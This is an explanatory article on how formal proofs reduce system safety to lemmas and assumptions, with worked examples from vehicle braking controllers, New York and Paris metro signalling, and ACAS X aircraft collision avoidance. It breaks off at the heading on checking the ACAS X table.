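# Can proving a few abstract safety principles guarantee that a whole system is safe?

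## What it means to reduce safety to a few proved principles

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, or a model of it, meets a precise written description of what it must do. Engineers use it where testing would leave too many cases unchecked, as in railway signalling, aircraft and operating-system kernels, and more recently in cars and robots. They often start from a single top-level requirement, such as "no two trains collide", and prove that it follows from a short list of simpler statements. Reviewers can then study the list instead of the whole system. Engineers have done this for metro signalling in New York.

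The *target property* is the top-level requirement. A *reduction* is a proof that the target property follows from lemmas and assumptions. A *lemma* is an intermediate statement about the system that engineers also prove. An *assumption* is a statement they use without proof, for example that the brakes deliver a certain force or that a driver obeys a signal. A *specification* is the precise written statement of what a system or component must do.

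A reduction gives a conditional guarantee about the real system: if the assumptions hold, the target property holds. A correct proof removes all doubt that the property follows from the assumptions, but not doubt about the assumptions themselves. This account still needs to be tested against real cases.

### A vehicle that must stop in time

A vehicle drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a fixed obstacle. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s². Its controller makes a new decision every 0.1 s. The property to prove is that the vehicle never reaches the obstacle while moving. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) proves a car controller of this kind safe, and the argument below follows its proof.

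The target property alone is too weak to steer by. A vehicle one metre from the obstacle at 20 m/s has not yet collided, but nothing can save it. The proof needs a stronger condition that excludes such doomed states. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at rate b covers v²/2b before it stops, so the condition on the distance left, d, is

d ≥ v²/2b

At 20 m/s this comes to 400/10 = 40 m. The condition will serve as an *invariant*, meaning a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. The reduction then has three lemmas:

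1. The invariant holds at the start.
2. Every control cycle preserves it.
3. It implies that there is no collision.

The first lemma is true because the engineers only consider vehicles that start with enough room to stop. The third is true because d is at least v²/2b, which is never negative. So d never drops below zero, and if d is zero, v must be zero too.

The work is in the second lemma, which splits into two cases. If the vehicle brakes for one cycle, it travels 1.975 m and slows to 19.5 m/s. Its stopping distance falls from 40 m to 38.025 m, which is also a drop of 1.975 m. Distance left and distance needed shrink together, so braking can never break the invariant. Accelerating can. With A for the maximum acceleration and T for the length of the cycle, the vehicle uses up vT + AT²/2 during the cycle and then needs (v + AT)²/2b to stop from its new, higher speed. The controller may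 therefore accelerate only if

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2b

With the numbers above, the vehicle travels 2.01 m, reaches 20.2 m/s and then needs 40.804 m to stop. The rule that comes out of the proof is to accelerate only if at least 42.8 m remain, and otherwise to brake. (The exact figure is 42.814 m. A programmer who rounds it down to 42.8 has already left the proof behind, by 14 millimetres.)

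These distances include no extra margin. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that works out such conditions automatically, and tests it on a model of a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. The program produced the same two formulas, except with "greater than" instead of "at least". The first formula is also the best possible, because if braking from now on does not keep the train safe, no other choice will.

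The rule permits acceleration beyond 42.8 m but doesn't require it. A *control envelope* is a rule that gives, for each state, all the control actions proved safe. One proof that the envelope is safe covers every controller that stays inside it, including a learned policy, whose behaviour comes from training instead of written rules.

### The same proof in symbols

A program changes its variables in jumps, while a vehicle moves continuously. Differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed in papers from 2007 on, describes both kinds of change in one language, so a computer can check the argument above line by line. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists applications to highway lane controllers, road intersections and surgical robots. The example needs only a few symbols.

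| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a := −b | set a to the value −b |
| ?P | carry on if P is true, otherwise discard this run |
| α ∪ β | do either α or β |
| α; β | do α, then β |
| α* | repeat α any number of times, including none |
| {v' = a & Q} | let v change at rate a, for any length of time during which Q stays true |
| [α] P | P is true after every run of α |

The whole safety claim is then one formula:

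init → [(control; motion)*] safe

In words: if the start condition holds, then however often the controller decides and the vehicle moves, the result is safe. For the braking vehicle the four parts are:

- init: v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/2b, with A, b and T all positive
- control: (?(d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2b); a := A) ∪ (a := −b)
- motion: t := 0; {d' = −v, v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T and v ≥ 0}
- safe: if d ≤ 0 then v = 0

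Because the formula uses symbols instead of particular speeds, one proof covers every combination of braking power, acceleration and cycle time that satisfies the start condition. The engineer gives an invariant to KeYmaera X, the proof program for this logic, which splits the claim into the same three lemmas as before: init → invariant, invariant → [control; motion] invariant, and invariant → safe. Finding the invariant is the hard part, and in the car study the researchers did it by hand.

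Small choices in the model can matter more than the proof effort. Selvaraj and colleagues also tried a less cautious controller, which computes the distance it needs from the requested acceleration instead of the worst case. Their first formula was wrong because it could approve a gentle braking request that carries the vehicle past the limit before it stops partway through a cycle. The proof attempt exposed the error because t ≤ T in the motion part makes the claim cover every moment of the cycle. If they had modelled only the end of each cycle, by requiring t = T, KeYmaera X would have accepted the wrong formula.

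A proof also depends on a *trusted base*, which is everything that must work for the proof to apply but that the proof does not cover. Here it includes KeYmaera X, the compiler that turns the control rule into machine code, and the processor that runs it. The base changes over time. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) reports that earlier proofs for a vehicle controller relied on proof commands that recent releases of KeYmaera X no longer offer, so the researchers had to redo the proofs from scratch.

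### Weaker brakes, and other ways for a sound proof to mislead

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. The controller still uses b = 5, so at 20 m/s it accepts a gap of 40 m. The vehicle needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop, so it reaches the obstacle still moving at roughly 9 m/s. The proof remains correct, but it doesn't cover this vehicle because it assumes braking at b.

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which shows that a system or model meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that the specification and the assumptions match the real world and what people want. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's question for each, "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. A proof is purely verification, so it can't replace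 validation such as measuring the brakes on wet asphalt. Luckcuck calls the difference between a design-time model of the environment and the world itself the "reality gap".

False numbers in an assumption can be caught by measurement. It is harder to catch an assumption so generous that it hides a bad controller. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) describe two ways this happens. In one, the modelled environment adapts to the controller, so a car that never brakes counts as safe because the obstacle always moves out of its way. In the other, the assumptions discard every situation in which the controller would have to act. This is possible because a failed test ?P deletes the run (see the table above), and [α] P concerns only the runs that are left. If none are left, [α] P is true for any P. The researchers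 prove conditions on the invariant that rule out both errors, but not other modelling mistakes, and they concede that nobody has a general notion of a correct model.

### Handing assumptions from one part to another

Some assumptions can themselves be proved. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, engineers prove each part of a system correct under assumptions about the other parts, and then prove that the other parts make those assumptions true. The pair of assumption and guarantee is called a *contract*. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines a contract in the usual way, as a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours. A component meets the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. Engineers may replace a contract with another that assumes no more and guarantees no less.

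In the car study, the safety controller's proof assumes that the ordinary driving software requests only accelerations within fixed bounds, and that the obstacle-reporting component reports each obstacle while d ≥ v²/2b still holds. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian turned both assumptions into written requirements on those components, and added a third, that the vehicle carries out the acceleration the safety controller sends. The obstacle-reporting component then needs its own proof, which will rest on assumptions about sensor range. At 20 m/s the sensors must detect a parked lorry at least 40 m away, so the requirement fails if a bend hides the lorry until it is 30 m away. Each further proof depends on more assumptions, and eventually on conditions that no component can guarantee, such as the grip of the road.

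This reasoning can seem circular, because the safety controller relies on the obstacle reports, and whether a report comes in time depends on the vehicle's speed, which the controller sets. Induction over time avoids the circularity, since each part relies on the others only up to the present step and guarantees its own behaviour for the next. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) traces this method to Misra and Chandy in 1981.

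Splitting the proof also keeps the invariants small. An invariant for a whole system must stay true after every step of every component, and Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, argue that this is the main reason such invariants become unmanageable. They find a separate invariant for each component, and together these form an invariant for the whole system. With some manual help, they used this method to find an invariant for an industrial protocol used at the database company MongoDB, which they say no existing automatic method could handle.

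Contracts also help identify which component is at fault. In *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a contract "fails" when its assumptions hold but its guarantee does not, and is "idle" when its assumptions do not hold. On the wet road, the brakes' contract fails and the controller's is idle. The vehicle hits the obstacle even though the controller has not violated its contract.

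### What the condition is worth in numbers

A reduction can also be read backwards: if the target property fails, at least one assumption was false. (This takes the trusted base as sound.) The chance of a collision is therefore no greater than the chance that at least one assumption fails, and that chance is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. Mathematicians call the second step the *union bound*. For five assumptions that each fail with probability 1 in 10,000 per hour,

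P(collision) ≤ 5 × 1/10,000 = 5 in 10,000 per hour

That is one in 2,000 hours, or about one every five and a half years for a vehicle used an hour a day, which is a weak guarantee for something with a mathematical proof.

The true risk may be much lower, because weak brakes do no harm in an hour without an emergency stop. The proof doesn't account for this, so a lower figure needs a separate argument. Knowing that the assumptions fail independently of one another makes little difference, since the chance that at least one fails is then 4.999 in 10,000. Making one of the five ten times more reliable lowers the bound only to 4.1 in 10,000, and the bound covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down.

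The figures also apply to only one setting. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a workshop series funded by the US National Science Foundation, warns that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. For example, a failure rate measured on dry motorways is not evidence of the failure rate on mountain roads in winter.

### Why the method suits safety better than performance

Computer scientists distinguish *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually does. Any violation of a safety property, such as a collision, occurs after finitely many steps. An invariant is therefore enough to prove safety, because if no single step can lead out of the good states, no sequence of steps can. No finite record can refute a liveness property, because the good event might still happen later.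 *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the usual proof method for liveness, which is to find a quantity that keeps falling and guarantees the good event once it reaches zero. Circular assumptions are also more dangerous for liveness properties. If each of two cars at a junction is required to go eventually only if the other eventually goes, both can meet the requirement by never moving.

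A system can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing, which is a lasting weakness of safety proofs. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) notes that "code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec", and a parked car meets the target property of the braking example. Engineers who want a useful vehicle have to require more. Some of these further requirements are also safety properties, such as a reply within two seconds, because a breach is visible as soon as the two seconds are up. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) treats a limit on the maximum response time as the safety part of a requirement and the average response time as belonging to the liveness part. An average over all of a system's runs is harder still, since no single run can show whether the system meets it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) places service level agreements, the contracts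 in which providers promise a certain quality of service, outside what properties of single runs can express.

Some proofs are about performance. The 2026 Autoware study proves that at least one control strategy brings the vehicle to its target. The 2022 car study proves that the less cautious controller, once corrected, never needs a larger safety distance before it intervenes than the worst-case controller does. At 20 m/s, with a request to hold speed steady, it intervenes at 42 m instead of 42.8 m. Test drives would be needed to find out whether passengers find either controller pleasant to ride with.

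## Metro signalling in New York and Paris: proving that trains cannot collide

In 2010 New York City Transit hired Thales to fit the Flushing line, route 7 of the New York subway, with communications-based train control (CBTC). Each train works out its own position and reports it by radio to trackside computers called zone controllers. These send back a movement authority limit, a point that the train must not pass. Trains can then run closer together than fixed signals allow. An older system, the interlocking, still sets the signals and moves the switches (the movable rails where tracks divide). It locks a switch in place before a train may run over it.

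New York City Transit also wanted a mathematical proof that the new system was safe. It gave the job to CLEARSY, a French engineering company that develops a proof tool, Atelier B. Sabatier (2016), in *Using Formal Proof and B Method at System Level for Industrial Projects*, dates the work from November 2010 to December 2012 and puts the effort at several person-years. CLEARSY proved three target properties:

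- Trains cannot collide with one another.
- No train can derail over an unlocked switch.
- No train under CBTC control can exceed its speed limit.

### A protection zone for every train

As with the single braking vehicle, "no collision" is too weak to serve as the invariant. CLEARSY therefore proved a stronger one, which Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *System level formal verification*, set out for the project. At every moment each train has a protection zone, a stretch of track such that:

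- no two zones overlap,
- every switch inside a zone is locked, and the zone holds no obstacle other than the train itself,
- if the zone stayed as it is, the train would remain inside it under its own braking.

The invariant needs the words "under its own braking" because, without them, a train that stays in its zone only by hitting the train in front would satisfy it.

When a train is under automatic control, its zone extends from a little behind its rear to the movement authority limit it has accepted. The zone includes space behind the train because trains can roll back. Under manual control, the zone can extend past the next trip stop by the longest possible overrun. A trip stop is a trackside device that triggers the brakes of a train passing a red signal. Another rule covers operators who drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see.

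The proof then covers every event that changes a zone. A zone may grow forwards into track that is free and locked, and may give up track behind the train that the train can no longer reach. Shortening a zone at the front is riskier, because the train might already be going too fast to stop within what remains. The system may do this only if the train will keep to the new limit, or once enough time or distance has passed for any train to have stopped.

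The argument about the zones relies on three further proofs, which show that trains brake in time, that the zone controllers track trains correctly, and that the on-board computer's estimates of position and speed are accurate to within known margins. These proofs assume that the brakes deliver a guaranteed minimum force and that nobody forges a radio message. They also assume that the gradients in the track database are right, which matters because a gradient can double the stopping distance. Finally, they assume that an operator who restarts a failed train by hand follows their training and drives on sight as far as the next signal.

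### From plain language to a book of assumptions

CLEARSY spent half of its effort on an argument in ordinary language. Its engineers tried to think of scenarios in which trains would collide, asked the Thales designers why each one could not happen, and wrote down the reasons. They held about four hours of conference calls every two weeks. Sabatier considered a statement well written if one could decide whether it was true or false in any possible scenario. Few statements met this standard at the first attempt, because the specialists knew each subsystem through its design details and almost never in terms of general properties.

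The engineers then rewrote the argument in Event-B, which took another third of the effort. An Event-B model consists of variables, events that change them, and invariants that every event must preserve. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Event-B grew out of the B method, a way of developing proved software, to cover whole systems, including their hardware and human operators. From each model, Atelier B generates the statements that need proof, called *proof obligations*. It proves as many as it can automatically, and engineers guide it through the rest.

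The last sixth of the effort went into the main product, which CLEARSY calls the "book of assumptions". For Flushing, this was five Word files in plain English, without the variable names from the models. Each assumption comes with a precise definition, the people competent to validate it, and an accident that could happen if it were false. The accident justifies including the assumption, and if nobody can think of one, the proof probably doesn't need it. CLEARSY's *System level formal (proof based) verification for the cbtc* adds that the customer can recheck the assumptions before the train control system enters service and after any later change.

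The method depends entirely on the people who validate the book, and an example from Sabatier and Burdy shows how hard their task can be. The on-board computer measures speed from the rotation of two axles, one of which has brakes but no motor. The assumption is that this axle cannot turn faster than the train is moving, because nothing drives it. But if the train slows sharply on slippery rails, the axle's momentum may keep it turning too fast. The engineers considered such cases unrealistic and kept the assumption. They may well be right, but this is an expert judgement about wheels and rails that Atelier B does not check.

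### A switch that unlocks too early

Sabatier uses route cancellation as a small example of the whole method. A line controller has set a train's route over a switch protected by a signal, and now wants to cancel the route and move the switch. Cancelling turns the signal red, but an approaching train may be too close to stop. The usual remedy is a timer that keeps the switch locked for a fixed delay if a train is already in the "approach zone" before the signal. If a detector registers the train beyond the signal, the switch stays locked until the train has cleared the route.

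A train running at 16 m/s (58 km/h) and braking at 0.64 m/s² needs 16²/(2 × 0.64) = 200 m and 16/0.64 = 25 s to stop, if the driver reacts instantly. The remedy works under three conditions, listed here as in a book of assumptions, with the accidents that justify them.

| Assumption | Suppose instead | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| The approach zone starts more than 200 m before the signal | It starts at 150 m, and the controller cancels with the train 180 m away | The switch unlocks at once, and the train stops 20 m past the signal |
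| The driver can see the signal from more than 200 m | The signal is visible only from 150 m, and the controller cancels with the train 300 m away | The switch unlocks at once, and the train passes the signal at 8 m/s |
| The unlocking delay is longer than 25 s | The delay is 20 s, and the controller cancels with the train 195 m away | The switch unlocks after 20 s, and the train stops 5 m past the signal |

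The accident with the short delay is the least obvious. After 20 s the train has covered 16 × 20 − 0.32 × 20² = 192 m and is still moving at 3.2 m/s. It is 3 m short of the signal, so no detector on the far side has registered it, and the switch unlocks. About one second later the train passes the red signal, and it stops 5 m beyond it, on a route where the switch is free to move.

Testing could easily miss this. A train less than 192 m away at the moment of cancellation has already passed the signal when the 20 s are up, so the detector keeps the switch locked. A train more than 200 m away stops in time. Only the 8 m in between are dangerous, and a train at full speed crosses them in half a second. A delay of 24 s still leaves a dangerous stretch of 32 cm. A proof must cover every position, so it fails unless the delay exceeds 25 s.

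When all three conditions hold, there are two cases. If the train has not yet entered the approach zone, or the driver cannot yet see the signal, more than 200 m remains when braking starts, and the train stops before the signal. Otherwise, the driver sees the red signal immediately and the train stops within 25 s, while the switch is still locked. It then either has stopped short of the signal and never reaches the switch, or has passed the signal, in which case the detector keeps the switch locked from then on. The Event-B model of this argument is about 80 lines long, and Atelier B proves it almost automatically.

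Sabatier and Burdy then point out that the assumptions are slightly false. The model treats the signal as a single point, but the driver loses sight of the signal a little before reaching it, and the detector takes over a little past it. A train that stops between these two points, which are a few metres apart, has no signal in view and has not triggered the detector. If the controller then cancels the route, the switch unlocks when the delay runs out, and a driver who last saw a green light may move off. The error is in the definition of one symbol, and a reviewer can find it only by comparing the model with the actual track.

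### What changed when engineers wrote the formulas

Sabatier reports that, despite this preparation, every plain-language argument CLEARSY turned into a formal model changed in the process. Usually this was because an assumption was ambiguous, meaning that in some scenario nobody could say whether it was true. Less often, the proof attempt exposed a real hazard.

One such hazard concerned emergency braking. When a train triggers its emergency brakes, the motors take a moment to cut out and the brakes to build up. CLEARSY found that if the train first rolled backwards while the motors were still cutting out, the calculation of its stopping distance could be wrong. Sabatier thinks that the slopes on the real track probably ruled this out, but nobody had checked them because nobody had noticed the case. The proof attempt added a condition to the list, which is a modest result for several person-years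 of work, but the hazard might not have been found otherwise.

### Reusing the proof, and the problem of an old interlocking

From November 2013 to July 2015, CLEARSY did a second project for New York City Transit, covering every CBTC system that complies with the operator's interface specifications, whichever company builds it. Reusing the Flushing models cut the workload by more than half. Because the suppliers had not yet produced their designs, CLEARSY assumed that each supplier's internal design would establish certain properties, and recorded these as "proof requests". The assumptions remain open until someone verifies them for an actual product.

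Paris posed a harder version of the same problem. Octys is the CBTC system that RATP, the operator of the Paris metro, has installed since 2010 on lines that keep their drivers. Different companies supply its parts, and Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier (2017), in *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System*, note that every part could meet its own requirements while the whole was still unsafe. RATP would then probably bear the responsibility. CLEARSY again proved that every train has a safe protection zone, and it sorted the hypotheses of the proof into three kinds:

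- requirements already in the design documents, which were the most common,
- unstated assumptions, which an authority in the relevant field had to confirm,
- new properties of some Octys mechanism, each of which needed its own proof in its own document.

The interlockings were the difficulty, because Octys runs on top of existing ones and CLEARSY had no detailed description of their design. CLEARSY assumed that they were all safe before Octys was added. Its engineers then only had to show that each new Octys function leaves the protection zones safe. This saved work, but it provides no evidence about the old equipment. If an interlocking has had a dangerous fault for decades, the proof does not apply to that line.

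The assumption also needs care in use, because a new function can disturb something that the old system's safety depended on. Interlockings detect trains with track circuits, electrical detectors that each cover one section of track. A broken track circuit reports its section as occupied, which is safe but holds up traffic. Octys therefore offers a backup, in which the zone controller works out from its own tracking whether the section is free. The interlocking treats the section as free if either source reports it free, so it registers an arriving train only once both report the section occupied. The zone controller takes longer to do this than the track circuit, which takes about 0.2 s. If the delay is too long, a train could leave one section before the interlocking registers it in the next. For a moment the interlocking would register the train in neither section, and it could unlock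 a switch in front of the train.

Call the longest delay in registering a section as occupied Tmax, and the shortest delay in registering it as free again Tmin. When the front of a train enters a new section, its rear still has one train length to go before it leaves the old one. This takes at least L/v, where L is the length of the shortest train and v is the highest speed. The new section shows as occupied after at most Tmax, and the old one shows as free after at least L/v + Tmin. The train is therefore always on record somewhere if

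Tmax − Tmin ≤ L/v

For a 75 m train at 20 m/s, the two delays may differ by up to 3.75 s. Déharbe and colleagues confirmed that the real values in Octys satisfy the condition, but the design documents contained neither the condition nor the reasoning behind it. Engineers who later shortened the trains or raised the speed limit would have had no reason to check it.

The route-cancellation problem also arises in another Octys function. A signal turns red when a controller cancels the route, but also when a train passes it. The zone controller often can't tell which has happened, because its information about the train's position is a few seconds old. Braking the train at every such red signal would constantly stop trains for no reason, but never braking could let a train run onto a cancelled route. The zone controller therefore waits for a limited time before ordering the train to brake. For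 the train in the example above, which needs 25 s of braking, an unlocking delay of 35 s allows a wait of up to 10 s. The proof produced a general formula for the longest safe wait, which suppliers can use to avoid needless stops.

CLEARSY also checked its models by removing assumptions one at a time. If the plain-language argument needs an assumption, the formal proof should fail without it. This check guards against some of the empty proofs described in the previous section. If assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so the proof would still succeed after an unrelated assumption was removed. The engineers also looked for requirements that the design documents marked as safety-critical but the proof never used. Either such a requirement was unnecessary or the proof had missed something. They read all the source documents in full, because a single paragraph could describe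 a function that bypasses everything in the models. Their work was still unfinished when the 2017 paper appeared.

### Proved software on Line 14, and why it was not enough elsewhere

Paris has used a different kind of proof for longer. Line 14 opened in 1998 as the first fully automatic line in the RATP network, and its developers used the B method for the software that keeps trains apart and supervises their speed. They started from an abstract specification and added detail in steps, proving each time that the new version still met the previous one. A program then translated the final version into the programming language Ada.

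As ter Beek and colleagues report, this took more than 115,000 lines of B and produced 27,800 proof obligations. The tools proved over 90% of them automatically, and engineers proved about 8%, or about 2,250, by hand. The developers ran no unit tests, the usual tests of individual pieces of code, on the safety-critical parts. They tested only the assembled software and the complete system. The later automatic shuttle at Roissy airport took 183,000 lines and produced 43,610 proof obligations.

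The results were very good for software. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2007), nobody found a bug in testing or in service after the proofs were complete, and the safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 nine years after the line opened.

Such a proof only verifies that the code meets its specification. If a specification required the software to release a section of track too early, the B method would produce code proved to do so.

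Alstom faced this limit with Urbalis 400, a CBTC system now in use on more than 100 lines. It had developed the zone controller's software with the B method, so it had proof that the code matched the specification. But the software's variables hold the computer's estimate of each train's position, and no proof connected those estimates to where the trains actually are. With CLEARSY and the University of Düsseldorf, Alstom built an Event-B model that includes both the estimated and actual positions. They proved that the software's protection envelope always covers the track the train actually occupies, given certain assumptions about how trains move and how detectors respond. Alstom can now use the model to check whether a change to the algorithms would undermine safety.

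The Flushing proof had the opposite gap. It covered the algorithms in some detail, down to how the on-board computer counts pulses from the wheel sensors, but nobody on CLEARSY's proof team examined the program code or the format of the track database. The system-level proof yields a list of properties that the software must have, and somebody else must show that the software has them. In Paris, RATP already verifies suppliers' source code by formal methods, and Déharbe and colleagues expected it to check the code against the Octys assumptions, but as of 2017 it had not yet done so.

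### Track data, failure rates and the proof tool

Proved code can still fail if the track data it uses is wrong. Siemens, which supplied the software for Line 14, writes one general program for a metro line and adds data about the local tracks, switches and routes. The proof covers the general program and makes assumptions about the data, such as that every switch in a sector has exactly one default position. In *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues describe the metro of San Juan in Puerto Rico, which has 16 stations and 17.2 km of track. Its proof depended on about 300 such assumptions.

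Atelier B is good at general arguments, but it ran out of memory on large tables of concrete values. It could not check about 80 of the 300 assumptions, and engineers spent roughly a month checking those by hand, partly on huge paper spreadsheets. Leuschel and colleagues adapted another tool, ProB, which checked all 300 in a few minutes and found exactly the same faults as the engineers. The data contained these faults even though the software had been proved. Siemens takes the data for this check from the finished Ada code rather than the original plans, so the check also covers copying mistakes.

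Checks of this kind have since become routine on railways, and they must be repeated whenever the track changes. They take little work compared with the original proof, and they confirm that several hundred assumptions hold for a particular line. No comparable calculation can confirm what is assumed about a driver who must proceed on sight.

Equipment failure also needs its own analysis. European railway standards require that a head-on collision happen less than once in 10⁹ hours (about 114,000 years). Sabatier and Burdy conclude that each assumption must fail at least that rarely. But the failure rates of separate assumptions can add up, so by the union bound, if a hundred assumptions share the limit equally, each must fail less than once in 10¹¹ hours. Engineers estimate such figures from component failure rates and redundancy, and the proof only identifies which failures matter. The target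 properties did not cover other dangers, such as fire and electrocution.

The proof tool, Atelier B, is part of the trusted base. CLEARSY's *A world first* (2025) announced that the tool had received a certificate for system-level safety proofs at the railway industry's highest safety level. It is certified as class T2, the railway standards' category for tools whose errors can leave a fault undiscovered but cannot introduce one into the running software. The certificate makes it less likely that a false proof will be accepted, but it does not reduce the risk of a false assumption.

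### What the years in service can show

The published accounts of these proofs do not show whether Flushing, the Octys lines or Line 14 have had a collision or derailment since the proofs were done. The Flushing presentation dates from before the new system entered service, and the Octys paper covers the analysis, not accidents. For Line 14, CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) claims more than 25 years of reliability, but CLEARSY sells the tool used to develop the software. An independent accident record would be better evidence.

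Even a record with no collisions could not confirm that a line meets the target. If a line averaged one collision about every eight years, it would still have about a 5% chance of going 25 years without one. So 25 years without a collision can rule out rates that high with reasonable confidence, but not a rate of one every hundred years, which is still far above the target of one in 114,000. Sabatier and Burdy make the same point about accident-free years in general. For accidents this rare, the case for safety has to come from the proof, the failure analysis and the people who checked the assumptions.

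## Aircraft collision avoidance: from a lookup table to neural networks

Engineers wrote the metro systems' rules, so CLEARSY could ask them why each rule was safe. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed for large aircraft, takes its advice from a table of numbers that a computer filled in by optimisation. No designer chose the individual entries, so there is no designer to ask why each one is safe.

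ACAS X is the successor to TCAS. The FAA began developing TCAS in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. Both systems are a last resort for when pilots and air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. ACAS X estimates the position and speed of any nearby aircraft, which engineers call the intruder. If it detects a risk, it gives the pilot an advisory by voice and on a display. The 16 advisories concern only climbing and descending, and range from "do not climb at more than 2,000 ft/min" to "climb at 2,500 ft/min or more".

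The target property is that the two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other at the same time.

### A table too large to verify

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes how the designers produced the table. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. They assigned a large penalty to a near collision, and a small one to each advisory because pilots will not accept a system that constantly interrupts them. A computer then calculated the expected score of every advisory in every state on a grid of distances, heights and speeds. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest grid points and chooses the advisory with the best score.

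An optimised table may still be unsafe, because it is the best compromise for the probabilities and penalties that the designers entered. It may allow a small risk of collision in return for far fewer alerts. Verifying the table directly would mean examining 29,212,664 interpolation regions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) estimates that this amounts to at least half a trillion cases, which is far more than proof tools for moving systems can handle.

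Jeannin and colleagues therefore kept the table out of the proof. For each advisory they worked out a safe region, the set of states from which following that advisory avoids a near collision. This splits the problem into two lemmas:

1. If ACAS X only gives advisories in their safe regions, no near collision happens.
2. The table only gives advisories in their safe regions.

The first lemma holds for any method of choosing advisories, so the safe regions together form a control envelope. The researchers proved this lemma in KeYmaera X, and it remains true when the FAA changes the table. The second lemma requires no reasoning about flight, and a computer can check it one state at a time. For the real table, it was false for some states.

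### How much room a climb needs

For an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, the model assumes that the pilot responds within 5 s and then accelerates upwards at g/4 or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. Infinitely many flight paths comply with this, but the proof only needs to cover the lowest. If the lowest path passes at least 100 ft above the intruder, so does every path above it.

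Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, both level and at the same height, and close at 800 ft/s. The target climb rate is 25 ft/s, and g/4 is about 8.04 ft/s². For the first 5 s the pilot has not reacted, and the aircraft stays level. It then takes 25/8.04 = 3.11 s to reach the target rate and gains

25²/(2 × 8.04) = 38.9 ft

on the way. The other 61.1 ft take 61.1/25 = 2.44 s. Gaining 100 ft therefore takes 5 + 3.11 + 2.44 = 10.55 s, or about 10.6 s. During that time the aircraft close by 8,440 ft, and they must still be 500 ft apart at the end, so the advisory is safe from a range of roughly 8,900 ft. If ACAS X gives it at 8,500 ft, the aircraft has gained only 86 ft when the intruder comes within 500 ft.

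The example assumes level flight during the delay, but the theorem allows for any pilot action in those 5 s, including pushing the nose down, up to a fixed limit on acceleration. With a limit of g/2, the aircraft could be 201 ft lower after 5 s and descending at 80 ft/s. Accelerating upward at g/4, it would need another 13 s to reach the required climb rate, and would then be 564 ft below its original height. It would be 100 ft above that height only after almost 45 s, so the advisory would be safe only from about 36,000 ft away. Passing far below the intruder is also safe, but a pilot who pushes down less hard might end up level with it. Jeannin and colleagues concede that such behaviour may be unrealistic. Allowing for more pilot behaviour makes the theorem more widely applicable, but it also makes more of the table's advice look unsafe.

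Most encounters are not head-on, but the researchers proved that they can treat the others as if they were. If neither aircraft changes its horizontal course or speed, the intruder moves in a straight line relative to the aircraft. All that matters is the distance n by which it would miss to one side. The 500 ft radius then shrinks to

√(500² − n²)

For an intruder that passes 300 ft to the side, this is 400 ft. If it passes more than 500 ft to the side, no near collision is possible at any height.

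### Two ways to write the same region

Each safe region has two definitions. The first requires the intruder to be far enough away, either horizontally or vertically, at every future moment. It is easy to understand and to use in a proof, but slow to evaluate because it covers infinitely many moments. The second is a list of inequalities that do not mention future moments, so a computer can evaluate them billions of times. Jeannin and colleagues first tried to prove safety directly from the inequalities and found it much harder. They then proved safety for the first definition and separately proved that the two definitions are equivalent.

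This took a great deal of manual work, which later tools reduce. Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022), in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, present a program that derives the inequalities automatically. Seen from the side, the cylinder is a rectangle, and as it moves along the flight path its corners trace most of the region's boundary. At the lowest point of a dive, however, the flat underside covers a small notch that the corners' paths miss. Using only the corners would misclassify an intruder in the notch as safe, so the program checks such points separately.

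A method from *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) makes the proof easier to maintain. Carrying the safety theorem over from the first definition to the second originally took more than 200 proof commands, because the two are equivalent only under certain start conditions. With the new method, the engineer proves the change only where it occurs and the tool extends it to the whole system, which cut the proof to 16 commands. Prebet and Platzer also used the method to turn a proof for a car controller that reacts instantly into one for a controller that reacts every T seconds. The resulting acceleration rule gives the 42.8 m in the braking example.

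### Checking the real table

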